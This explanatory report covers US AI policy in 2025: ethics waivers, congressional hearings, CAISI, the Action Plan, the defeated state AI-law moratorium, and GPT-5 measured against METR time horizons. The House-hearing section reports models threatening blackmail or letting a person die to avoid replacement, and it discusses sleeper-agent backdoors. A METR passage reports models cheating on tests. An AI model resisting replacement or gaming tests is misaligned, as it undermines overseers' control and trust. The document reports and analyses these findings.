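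Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. Sacks got two, one for crypto and one for AI. The White House stated in the waivers that he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in both fields, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" without any rigorous analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance.

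Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had "cost me a lot of money". He and Craft did sell more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune. He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver, as The Lever noted, so the office's approval may have carried less weight than it would have at another time.

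Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks, said that Sacks's conflicts of interest troubled him less than "his judgment". He thought that Sacks cared about the industry's dominance and not about public safety, and said that a nail salon on Capitol Hill faced ten times as many regulations as an AI laboratory. Sacks's investments don't show whether selling chips to the Emirates strengthens America, but they matter where the public has to take an official's judgment on trust. The public has to do so on how soon Huawei could replace Nvidia, for example, because much of the evidence is secret or commercial. Sacks gave up a lot when he sold holdings to take the job, but he kept an interest in hundreds of companies that would probably do better under light regulation.

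### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, almost two years after he had asked senators to license companies like his. The other witnesses came from Microsoft, AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. The chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, had named the hearing "Winning the AI Race". He asked whether America would keep its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or adopt "the command and control policies of Europe".

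According to the R Street Institute, Altman now said that having to get the government's approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". In a harsher summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman rejected any requirement that developers vet their systems before releasing them. The difference is important because a law could require a company to test its model without letting an official block the release. Even on the milder reading, he was rejecting the central feature of the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023.

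He was lukewarm about less intrusive measures. When Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, should set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He said it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules. But he agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that a risk-based approach made sense. He told Brian Shatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that "some policy is good", but that as he had learned more about how the world worked, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far and have really bad consequences".

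In 2023 Altman had tied the need for a license to the approach of AGI, so two years of progress should have strengthened the case for one. He could consistently have argued that AGI was still too far off, or that a license was the wrong tool, but his explanation to Schatz was about the dangers of regulation, not the technology. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the two hearings and asked, "What changed?" Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The R Street Institute, which welcomed the change, thought the new White House was probably part of the reason.

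The senators' focus had changed too. Mowshowitz found almost no mention of catastrophic risks at the hearing and no mention of a threat to human existence. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked about "Terminator and Skynet" before asking each witness to say in five words or less what they needed from the government to win the race.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, was the government's main body for testing AI models. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" for too long, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard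 Lutnick*, 2025). The complaint was odd because the institute could not force companies to follow its standards. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick also promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

The announcement's list of tasks suggests that the work changed less than the name. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models for abilities that could threaten national security, and help write voluntary standards. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. But CAISI would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, duties that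 were new in tone.

Lutnick's department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It did not name loss of control, though the wording allowed for it if a test could demonstrate the risk. The department also listed "covert, malicious behavior", but only in systems from adversary countries. The new instructions therefore covered a Chinese model with a hidden back door more clearly than an American model that deceived its own developers.

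### What the Action Plan kept

The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, and Trump signed three executive orders along with it, including one to promote exports of American AI. The Plan is nonbinding, as McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* notes. It lists actions for federal agencies under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Many of these actions are deregulatory. The White House asked agencies to find rules that hinder AI and revise or repeal them, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations for legal theories that burden AI companies. NIST was to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risk.

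The Plan also contains more safety research than Vance's speech might have suggested. It calls for a program on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces a given answer. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even when it misbehaves, and robustness is the ability to work reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The Plan's reason, in a passage Breaking Defense quotes, is that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. This concern is about weapons and intelligence systems that commanders cannot rely on, but people who fear losing control of AI would want much the same research.

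CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Agencies would also invite outside experts to attack AI systems and report weaknesses. The Plan would require laboratories that receive federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. This screening addresses misuse at a later stage than model testing, because someone who gets a dangerous recipe from an AI model still has to obtain the material.

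Researchers who worried about advanced AI mostly welcomed these parts. LawAI thought each of the three interpretability proposals would be useful for frontier AI security. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, a think tank that studies AI security, called the DARPA program "great to see" and wanted it to cover how AI agents behave when they interact, which he suggested companies might neglect. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, was less positive. It listed the behavior of models that even their designers do not fully understand among the "high-stakes gaps" in the White House plan, where Washington might need to be more active.

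The Plan did not require developers to test a model, report the results or delay a release, so it did not restore what Trump had revoked in January. CAISI could not issue regulations, as the law firm Steptoe notes, although its findings could later prompt other agencies to do so. Companies could legally decline to cooperate with CAISI. In July Sacks put his name to the Plan, which called for the government to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", but in August he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong".

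The Plan said federal agencies awarding AI funds should consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. But it also said Washington should respect states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The passage did not explain how an agency would tell a prudent law from a burdensome one, or which grants were at stake. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that liked much of the Plan's safety work, warned that the funding condition could alienate Republicans who valued their states' autonomy.

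## June–July 2025: a House hearing on losing control of AI, and the 99–1 Senate vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from Trump's budget bill that would have used federal money to discourage state AI laws. The Action Plan included a similar idea three weeks later. In the week before the vote, at a House committee hearing on competition with China, members of both parties asked whether people might lose control of AI. Hardly anyone who opposed the provision in the Senate cited that risk as a reason.

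### Beall's two races

The House Select Committee on the CCP can investigate and hold hearings, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor. Its notice of the June 25 hearing, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), said the committee would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in the "AI arms race". The three witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; and Jack Clark, who spoke for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

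Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first, which he called the commercial race, is also for military and geopolitical advantage, and the country that leads it benefits. He described it as great-power politics "played with new pieces". The second is a race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. If they did, it would matter little which country had built it.

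Beall (2025) wrote more bluntly in his testimony that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that the United States might need a treaty to keep the competition from ending in mutual destruction. At the hearing, he spoke of a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, provided the two countries could find a way to verify any agreement.

This distinction is hard to maintain because both races use the same chips and engineers, and largely the same models. Beall wanted to win the commercial race through "deregulation and acceleration", but a company that builds better commercial models sooner will also reach superintelligence sooner, if it can be reached at all. He partly addressed this problem when he told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that what counts is each country's speed relative to the other. If export controls set China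 back by a year, American developers can spend some of that year on testing and still be ahead. But that depends on the controls working, and Beall himself cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in the previous year.

Beall's most concrete request was for a classified program to test AI systems for the risk of losing control of them and the risk that someone would turn them into weapons. He said Congress urgently needed this data to make informed choices for the public. CAISI already tested models under voluntary agreements, but its evaluations were unclassified. Classification would let testers use what the government knows about weapons and avoid publishing a guide to a model's most dangerous abilities. But it would also prevent outside researchers from checking whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or a poor test. Beall did not say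 which agency should run the program or whether companies would have to take part, and he left the idea out of his written testimony.

### Blackmail, sleeper agents and a red line

Clark told the committee that companies could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, by late 2026 or early 2027. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and more money for CAISI to test models. He also described an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some versions, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said models from every major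 AI company behaved similarly when tested.

The experiment showed that a model could choose a harmful way to avoid being replaced without anyone asking it to. Because the researchers had supplied both the motive and the means, the result could not be used to estimate how often a model would do so in ordinary work. Clark said the researchers had created an extreme situation and that nobody had yet seen the behavior in the real world.

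Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, brought up a harsher experiment, in which an AI named Alex could avoid being replaced by letting a man named Kyle die. He asked Clark whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark first talked about "edge-case scenarios", but when Krishnamoorthi pressed him, he said that it had.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of safety research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with CAISI. His answer did not explain how anyone would fix such a problem. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another way. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that such a "sleeper agent", which seems normal until a trigger word or phrase sets it off, could be built. He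 estimated that an Anthropic team would need a month to check a model for this. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to describing recursive self-improvement. He said AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control, and asked how the United States could use this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark said that if a system very occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. Moran also asked what line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross. Beall said the danger starts when a system at the level of AGI can build its successors, and called this "the very clear red line".

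Moran had asked where to stop China, but figures in Clark's written testimony suggest that an American company would reach that line first. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model. The newest version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, achieved a median speedup of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and the tests covered only one kind of research task.

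In July 2026, Moran and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems, with consequences for the whole world even if the United States kept control of its own. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AGI that everyone would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers. Her questions challenged the view that winning the AI race was enough, because winning would not protect Americans from a runaway system, whether it was built by a rival or in the United States.

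### Speed against safety

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, and asked whether getting safety right would slow America down. Clark said there was no trade-off so far, and that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars. His argument is good for faults that customers notice, since a business will not pay for a model that leaks its files. It is weaker when most of the harm falls on people other than the customer. Even seat belts became standard largely because state and federal laws required them.

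Mahnken's answer to the same question was "Absolutely." He worried that Americans would dwell too much on everything that might go wrong, and suspected that no similar conversation was taking place in China. He gave no evidence for this, and several prominent Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, had already joined Western colleagues in public statements about catastrophic risks from AI. But when Dunn asked him what mistakes Congress might make, Mahnken named leaving everything to the market before he named overregulation.

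Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He said that the first nation to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Beall thought nobody could win that race. Clark told Torres that the comparison to the Manhattan Project was imperfect because private companies had developed frontier AI, but he agreed on the need for domestic energy and computing power. Torres then criticized the budget bill, which he said would all but repeal tax credits for clean energy while China was adding generating capacity eight times as fast as the United States. Anthropic estimated that the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027.

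Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an international agreement, similar to the Geneva Conventions, to limit what adversaries might do with AI in extreme cases. Mahnken could not suggest any terms and thought the world was very far from such an agreement. Beall said the United States needed to know what it wanted on three subjects: AI's effect on the strategic balance (for example, through new missiles or missile defenses), autonomous weapons, and superintelligence.

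Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether outside verification should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark said it was too early, because government and industry first had to agree on tests, ideally within a year. If that took a year, Congress would have perhaps six months to pass a law before Clark expected powerful AI to arrive.

### The AGI Safety Act

Krishnamoorthi opened his remarks on AGI with a clip of what he called a "rogue AI army" from the *Matrix* films. He said no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe", and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The bill would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans.

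The LessWrong post *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress* urged readers to support the bill, which he had not yet introduced and appears never to have introduced. He published no text of the bill and described only two requirements, which he called common sense.

Both would have been difficult to draft. "Human values" could mean almost anyone's values, and Clark had told the committee, as an example, that DeepSeek tests its models for alignment with Chinese Communist Party doctrine. Congress would have to specify whose values count and what test a model must pass. If it required AGI to obey human laws, it would also have to decide whom to punish for violations, since nobody can fine or imprison a model. A law that made the developer liable would be very different from one that made the customer who gave the instructions liable.

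A ban on releasing unsafe AGI would also come too late to prevent the danger Moran described. A company could spend months using an AI system to design its successor without releasing either one to the public. To cover that, the bill would have to regulate how companies use models internally.

### Had Congress woken up?

Some people who followed AI policy were delighted with the hearing. Transformer's newsletter that week, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, described a level of awareness among lawmakers that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Abby Babby, 2025) argued that policymakers already knew AI was important and now needed to hear what America should do about it.

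At the Senate hearing in May, a senator mentioned Skynet as a joke. Seven weeks later, Republicans and Democrats on a House committee devoted to China asked about experiments in which models resisted being replaced. Their questions were more specific than most of those Altman faced in 2023, partly because researchers now had experiments to describe.

But only four of the 14 members who spoke at the hearing (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran) raised the possibility of AI systems acting against people's wishes. The others asked mostly about chips, data centers, espionage, jobs and how to stay ahead. In a survey that summer, the R Street Institute called the race with China the dominant congressional concern about AI. Even Krishnamoorthi introduced AGI by warning that China would use it to "surveil and suppress us", and he spent much of his question time on DeepSeek and Nvidia.

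On the day of the hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Moolenaar also had a bill that would require advanced chips to report their location. Both bills had text and cosponsors, while the AGI Safety Act had only been announced. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a later review of members' public statements, found few who took AGI seriously.

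The enthusiasts were right about a handful of members but too hopeful about Congress as a whole. The hearing did show that a few offices were now preparing for the subject, since a member's good questions are usually written by staff. It also showed that members could discuss loss of control as a matter of national security, which made it easier for Republicans to raise.

### Ten years without state AI laws

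The optimistic newsletter acknowledged that Congress seemed about to stop the states from regulating AI for a decade, and that this was strong evidence against its view.

The House had passed its budget bill in May by a single vote. The bill would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions. It would not have replaced those laws with federal rules. Dunn, Johnson and Moran had all voted for the bill, though a vote on a large tax and spending package is weak evidence of a member's views on AI.

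Supporters again argued that the ban would prevent a patchwork of state laws. Large technology companies wanted it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*, and the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on ads supporting the ban.

At the June 25 hearing, LaHood asked the witnesses about the moratorium. Clark wanted a federal framework based on transparency and on making AI companies safer and more secure. He warned that without one, an accident could lead to extreme overregulation, an argument for acting early that the industry had its own reasons to accept. Moulton pointed out that Congress might learn from what the states tried. Clark agreed that without a federal framework, the country should keep the option of state action, because so little time remained. This was the clearest argument against the moratorium based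 on advanced AI. If transformative systems might arrive within two years, a ban on state enforcement until 2035 would cover the whole period in which the rules mattered most.

### Why $500 million was different from $42.5 billion

A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws was clearly vulnerable to a Byrd rule objection in a reconciliation bill, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, redrafted it as a condition on federal broadband funds. A state could still enforce its AI laws, but it would lose those funds.

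The funds belonged to BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal program to extend high-speed internet access. Cruz's bill would have added $500 million, and he said the condition applied only to the new money. Opponents feared that a state might lose its share of the entire program. On June 22, the parliamentarian said the provision satisfied the Byrd rule. On June 26, reports emerged that she had reopened the discussion, apparently to have Cruz make clear that only the $500 million was at stake.

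The difference would have been enormous for a state deciding whether to comply. Take an invented state entitled to 4% of the money:

- If the condition covered all $42.5 billion, enforcing its AI laws could cost the state $1.7 billion.
- If it covered only the new $500 million, enforcement would cost $20 million.

If the state's leaders think their AI laws are worth $100 million a year to residents, they would probably suspend them to save $1.7 billion, which the state may already have promised to towns and contractors, but they would not do so for $20 million. The larger condition therefore works almost like a prohibition, while a state can turn down the smaller one.

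Transformer expected California and New York in particular to consider turning down the money. Both states were large and rich, and had the most ambitious plans to regulate advanced AI. New York's legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, which would put safety obligations on frontier developers, and the governor had yet to sign or veto it. California's legislature had passed a similar bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. With only $500 million at stake, the moratorium might have suspended AI laws in poorer, more rural states without stopping frontier regulation in the two states that mattered most to AI companies. Cruz's narrower condition would have made the provision safer under Senate rules but much less useful to its supporters.

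### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

Cruz still had to secure enough votes for the moratorium. On the day of the House hearing, according to Transformer, a group of Republican senators including Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly sent Majority Leader John Thune a letter opposing it. Rick Scott, Ron Johnson and Kevin Cramer had also expressed dissatisfaction. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted together, they needed only four Republicans to strike the moratorium.

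Blackburn had been one of the provision's most prominent critics, so her support would have made it easier to defend. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, she had argued that the original language would undermine state protections for children online and for consumers' privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut the ban from ten years to five and to exempt certain state laws.

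Critics said that a state could still lose the right to enforce an exempted law if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. For example, a state might require chatbot companies to verify the age of every user in order to protect children. A company could argue that checking millions of adults is a disproportionate burden. The state would then have to defend a law that the exemption was supposed to protect, with its broadband money in doubt.

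Blackburn withdrew her support on Monday, June 30, saying that the provision could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*). She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law before it blocked states from regulating AI. That evening she joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to strike the moratorium from the bill (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)).

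Cruz blamed the collapse on opponents who "hated the moratorium", including China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader. As PBS pointed out, he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it.

The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Cruz voted for it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted against it. The House later accepted the Senate's version, and Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4.

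The 99–1 vote overstates how many senators opposed preemption, since Cruz, for one, clearly did not. Once the deal had failed and a majority was ready to strike the ban, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and could expect attack ads if they did. The vote shows only that this particular ban had become impossible to defend. Even Cantwell said that removing the moratorium would let senators work on a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn.

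### What the opponents were defending

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was the most prominent member of Congress to connect the moratorium with machines escaping control. She said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines" by taking away states' rights for ten years, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Even she put much of her emphasis on federalism. Her vote mattered because the House had passed its version narrowly and would have to approve any changes the Senate made.

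The 260 state lawmakers who urged Congress to drop the provision, half of them Republicans, were also concerned about states' rights. Blackburn argued for protecting children and artists. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cantwell defended state action on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Some Republicans objected that the ban put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

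These objections united people who agreed on little else and gave senators examples that voters could understand. Parents could support a law against sexual deepfakes of teenagers whatever they thought about superintelligence. But most opponents were defending laws that had nothing to do with frontier models. A better-drafted ban could exempt laws on child safety, artists' voices and consumer fraud, leave existing broadband money alone, and still stop New York from enforcing the RAISE Act. For about a day, Blackburn had been willing to consider a similar ban.

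## August 2025: GPT-5 disappoints, and White House officials call imminent AGI disproved

Five weeks after the Senate struck the moratorium from Trump's budget bill, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many users were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Within weeks Sriram Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". A member of Congress who believed them would have little reason to spend time on rules for AGI, though neither man was arguing against a particular bill.

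### What OpenAI promised and what it released

People expected a leap partly because of the name. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* explains that OpenAI had given each earlier whole number to a bigger model trained with far more compute. It had also been 29 months since GPT-4. Altman raised expectations further. On a podcast in July he compared AI developers to the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and on the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*. He said talking to GPT-5 felt like talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject. But he did not call it AGI, and told reporters it still lacked something important because it could not keep learning after its release.

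GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT on August 7 as a set of models behind a router, a program that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasons at length. It was not significantly bigger than its predecessors. The router broke on the first day, so the fast, weaker model often answered hard questions. OpenAI had also set tight usage limits and withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model whose personality many users preferred. Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up some things", and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

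Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote in the New York Times that GPT-5 made baffling errors on simple math and old riddles, and that making models bigger was no longer producing worthwhile gains. People had altered some of the riddles to trick models that knew the originals. His claim about size was hard to test on GPT-5, since OpenAI had not made it much bigger.

GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April, but a very large one on the GPT-4 of 2023. OpenAI had released so many models in between that few people experienced the change all at once. Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name GPT-5 to o3. In the week after the launch, an OpenAI system that was not on sale scored high enough for a gold medal in an international programming contest for high school students. The public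 might have judged the same technology differently if OpenAI had used the name for o3 or saved it for something like the contest system.

### Sacks's argument, premise by premise

Sacks published his post on Saturday, August 9, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. The post is about 600 words long and never mentions GPT-5 by name. He praised the latest models' "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance". But he disputed the forecast that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence", and thought the opposite was happening.

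His first piece of evidence was that the leading models had similar scores. This is evidence against one laboratory pulling far ahead of the others, but it is little evidence of how fast they are all improving. METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of a task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. In its original measurements, four leading models released between April and August 2025 had similar horizons, at 94 minutes for o3, 109 for xAI's Grok 4, 114 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 138 for GPT-5. The first GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, so even the shortest of the four horizons was about 17 times as long.

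AI companies that are close now may also not stay close. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both companies' models double in ability every four months. The leader's model is then about 1.7 times as capable. If AI systems take over the research and the models start to double in ability every month, the same three-month lead makes the leader's model eight times as capable. Sacks could fairly reply that rivals this close would reach the same stage soon afterwards and would copy or steal the leader's methods. That makes a single winner less likely, but it doesn't slow any company's progress.

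His second observation was that companies kept overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He was right, and this implies that no company had achieved a rapid takeoff by August 2025. But hardly anyone had predicted one by then. *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind, came out in April 2025 and predicted unreliable AI agents in 2025 and the automation of AI research in 2027. Events in 2025 could lag behind its earlier predictions, which would be a reason to trust it less, but they could not yet disprove its main prediction, for 2027.

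Third, Sacks noted that models were specializing, for example in coding or math, instead of one becoming "all-knowing". But to speed up AI research, a model needs to be good at writing code and running experiments, not to know everything, and coding was one of the specialties he listed.

Sacks also argued that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them and check their work, so he called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, responded with a survey in which layoffs jumped 140% in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month's figure for such a broad category does not refute Sacks. However, a model that waits for instructions may still be hard to control, because it may not follow them. METR's *Progress Report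 June-August 2025* (2025) describes models that cheated on tests even though they were aware that the user would not want them to.

The rest of the post is mostly about power. Sacks thought the most likely bad outcome was that government and a dominant AI company would together censor and control people, and he was glad that five American companies were competing on frontier models. Competition is a good protection against that danger but does much less to prevent loss of control. Any of five companies building systems they cannot reliably correct could lose control of one, and competition gives each a reason to hurry. At the June hearing, Jill Tokuda had asked what would follow if any country lost control of its AI, which could also happen without a single winner.

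Sacks hedged more than his opening line suggests. "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," he wrote, and he gave "no guarantee" that the balance between companies would last. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the whole post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title "David Sacks is correct." Cowen was "quite pleased with GPT-5" but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian, so the argument did not depend on GPT-5 being a failure.

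### "Effectively proven wrong"

Krishnan made a stronger claim with less support. In a post on X, he called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" and said he would write about it separately. He did not say in the post how soon AGI would have had to arrive to count as imminent.

GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for his claim if he meant that AGI would not arrive within six months or a year. OpenAI, the most prominent AI company, had used its best-known name for a refinement, so it probably had nothing close to AGI ready to sell. But no product released in 2025 could have ruled out AGI within five years. Jack Clark, who had told the House committee in June to expect powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, said at the end of August that he still thought things were on track.

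Some forecasts had failed. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September even commentators who expected rapid progress agreed that this had not happened. That is a good reason to discount Anthropic's dates, but it is far from showing that AGI is decades away.

Even Marcus, who called the chances of AGI by 2027 remote, estimated that it was roughly eight to 15 years away. In 2023 he had told senators that AGI might take 50 years. His new estimate put it between 2033 and 2040, and the House's moratorium on state AI laws would have lasted until 2035. Someone could accept everything Marcus wrote about GPT-5 and still want Congress to start preparing.

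### What METR measured

METR's time horizons are the best available check on whether progress had slowed, because METR tested GPT-5 and earlier models on many of the same tasks. Its staff first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. They then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. Its general form is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

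Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore does not mean that GPT-5 had even odds on every two-hour task, and it is also not a measure of how long the model worked unattended.

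In March 2025, METR had reported that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes would double a little over four times in the 29 months to August 2025, reaching roughly an hour and a half. GPT-5's horizon was longer than that. Transformer made the same point to Sacks at the time, writing that GPT-5 fitted the exponential trend perfectly.

METR (2026) later recalculated the horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170. In minutes, with its confidence intervals in brackets, the results were:

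| Model | Released | Original tasks | Larger set of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed, so the figure of two hours and 17 minutes should not be treated as precise. The trend is more reliable than any single value, but its speed also depends on the choice of tasks and dates. On the larger set of tasks, the doubling time is 131 days counting from 2023 but 89 days counting from 2024. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it rated at eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the others.

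Reading the horizon as a distance to AGI has deeper problems. METR's tasks are self-contained problems that a computer can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what happened last month. In METR's randomized trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their projects when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them faster. When METR gave some of the same work to an AI agent, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

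In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 26 AI models to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute tasks and 30-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 lies in that easier range, while the growth since GPT-5 lies outside it.

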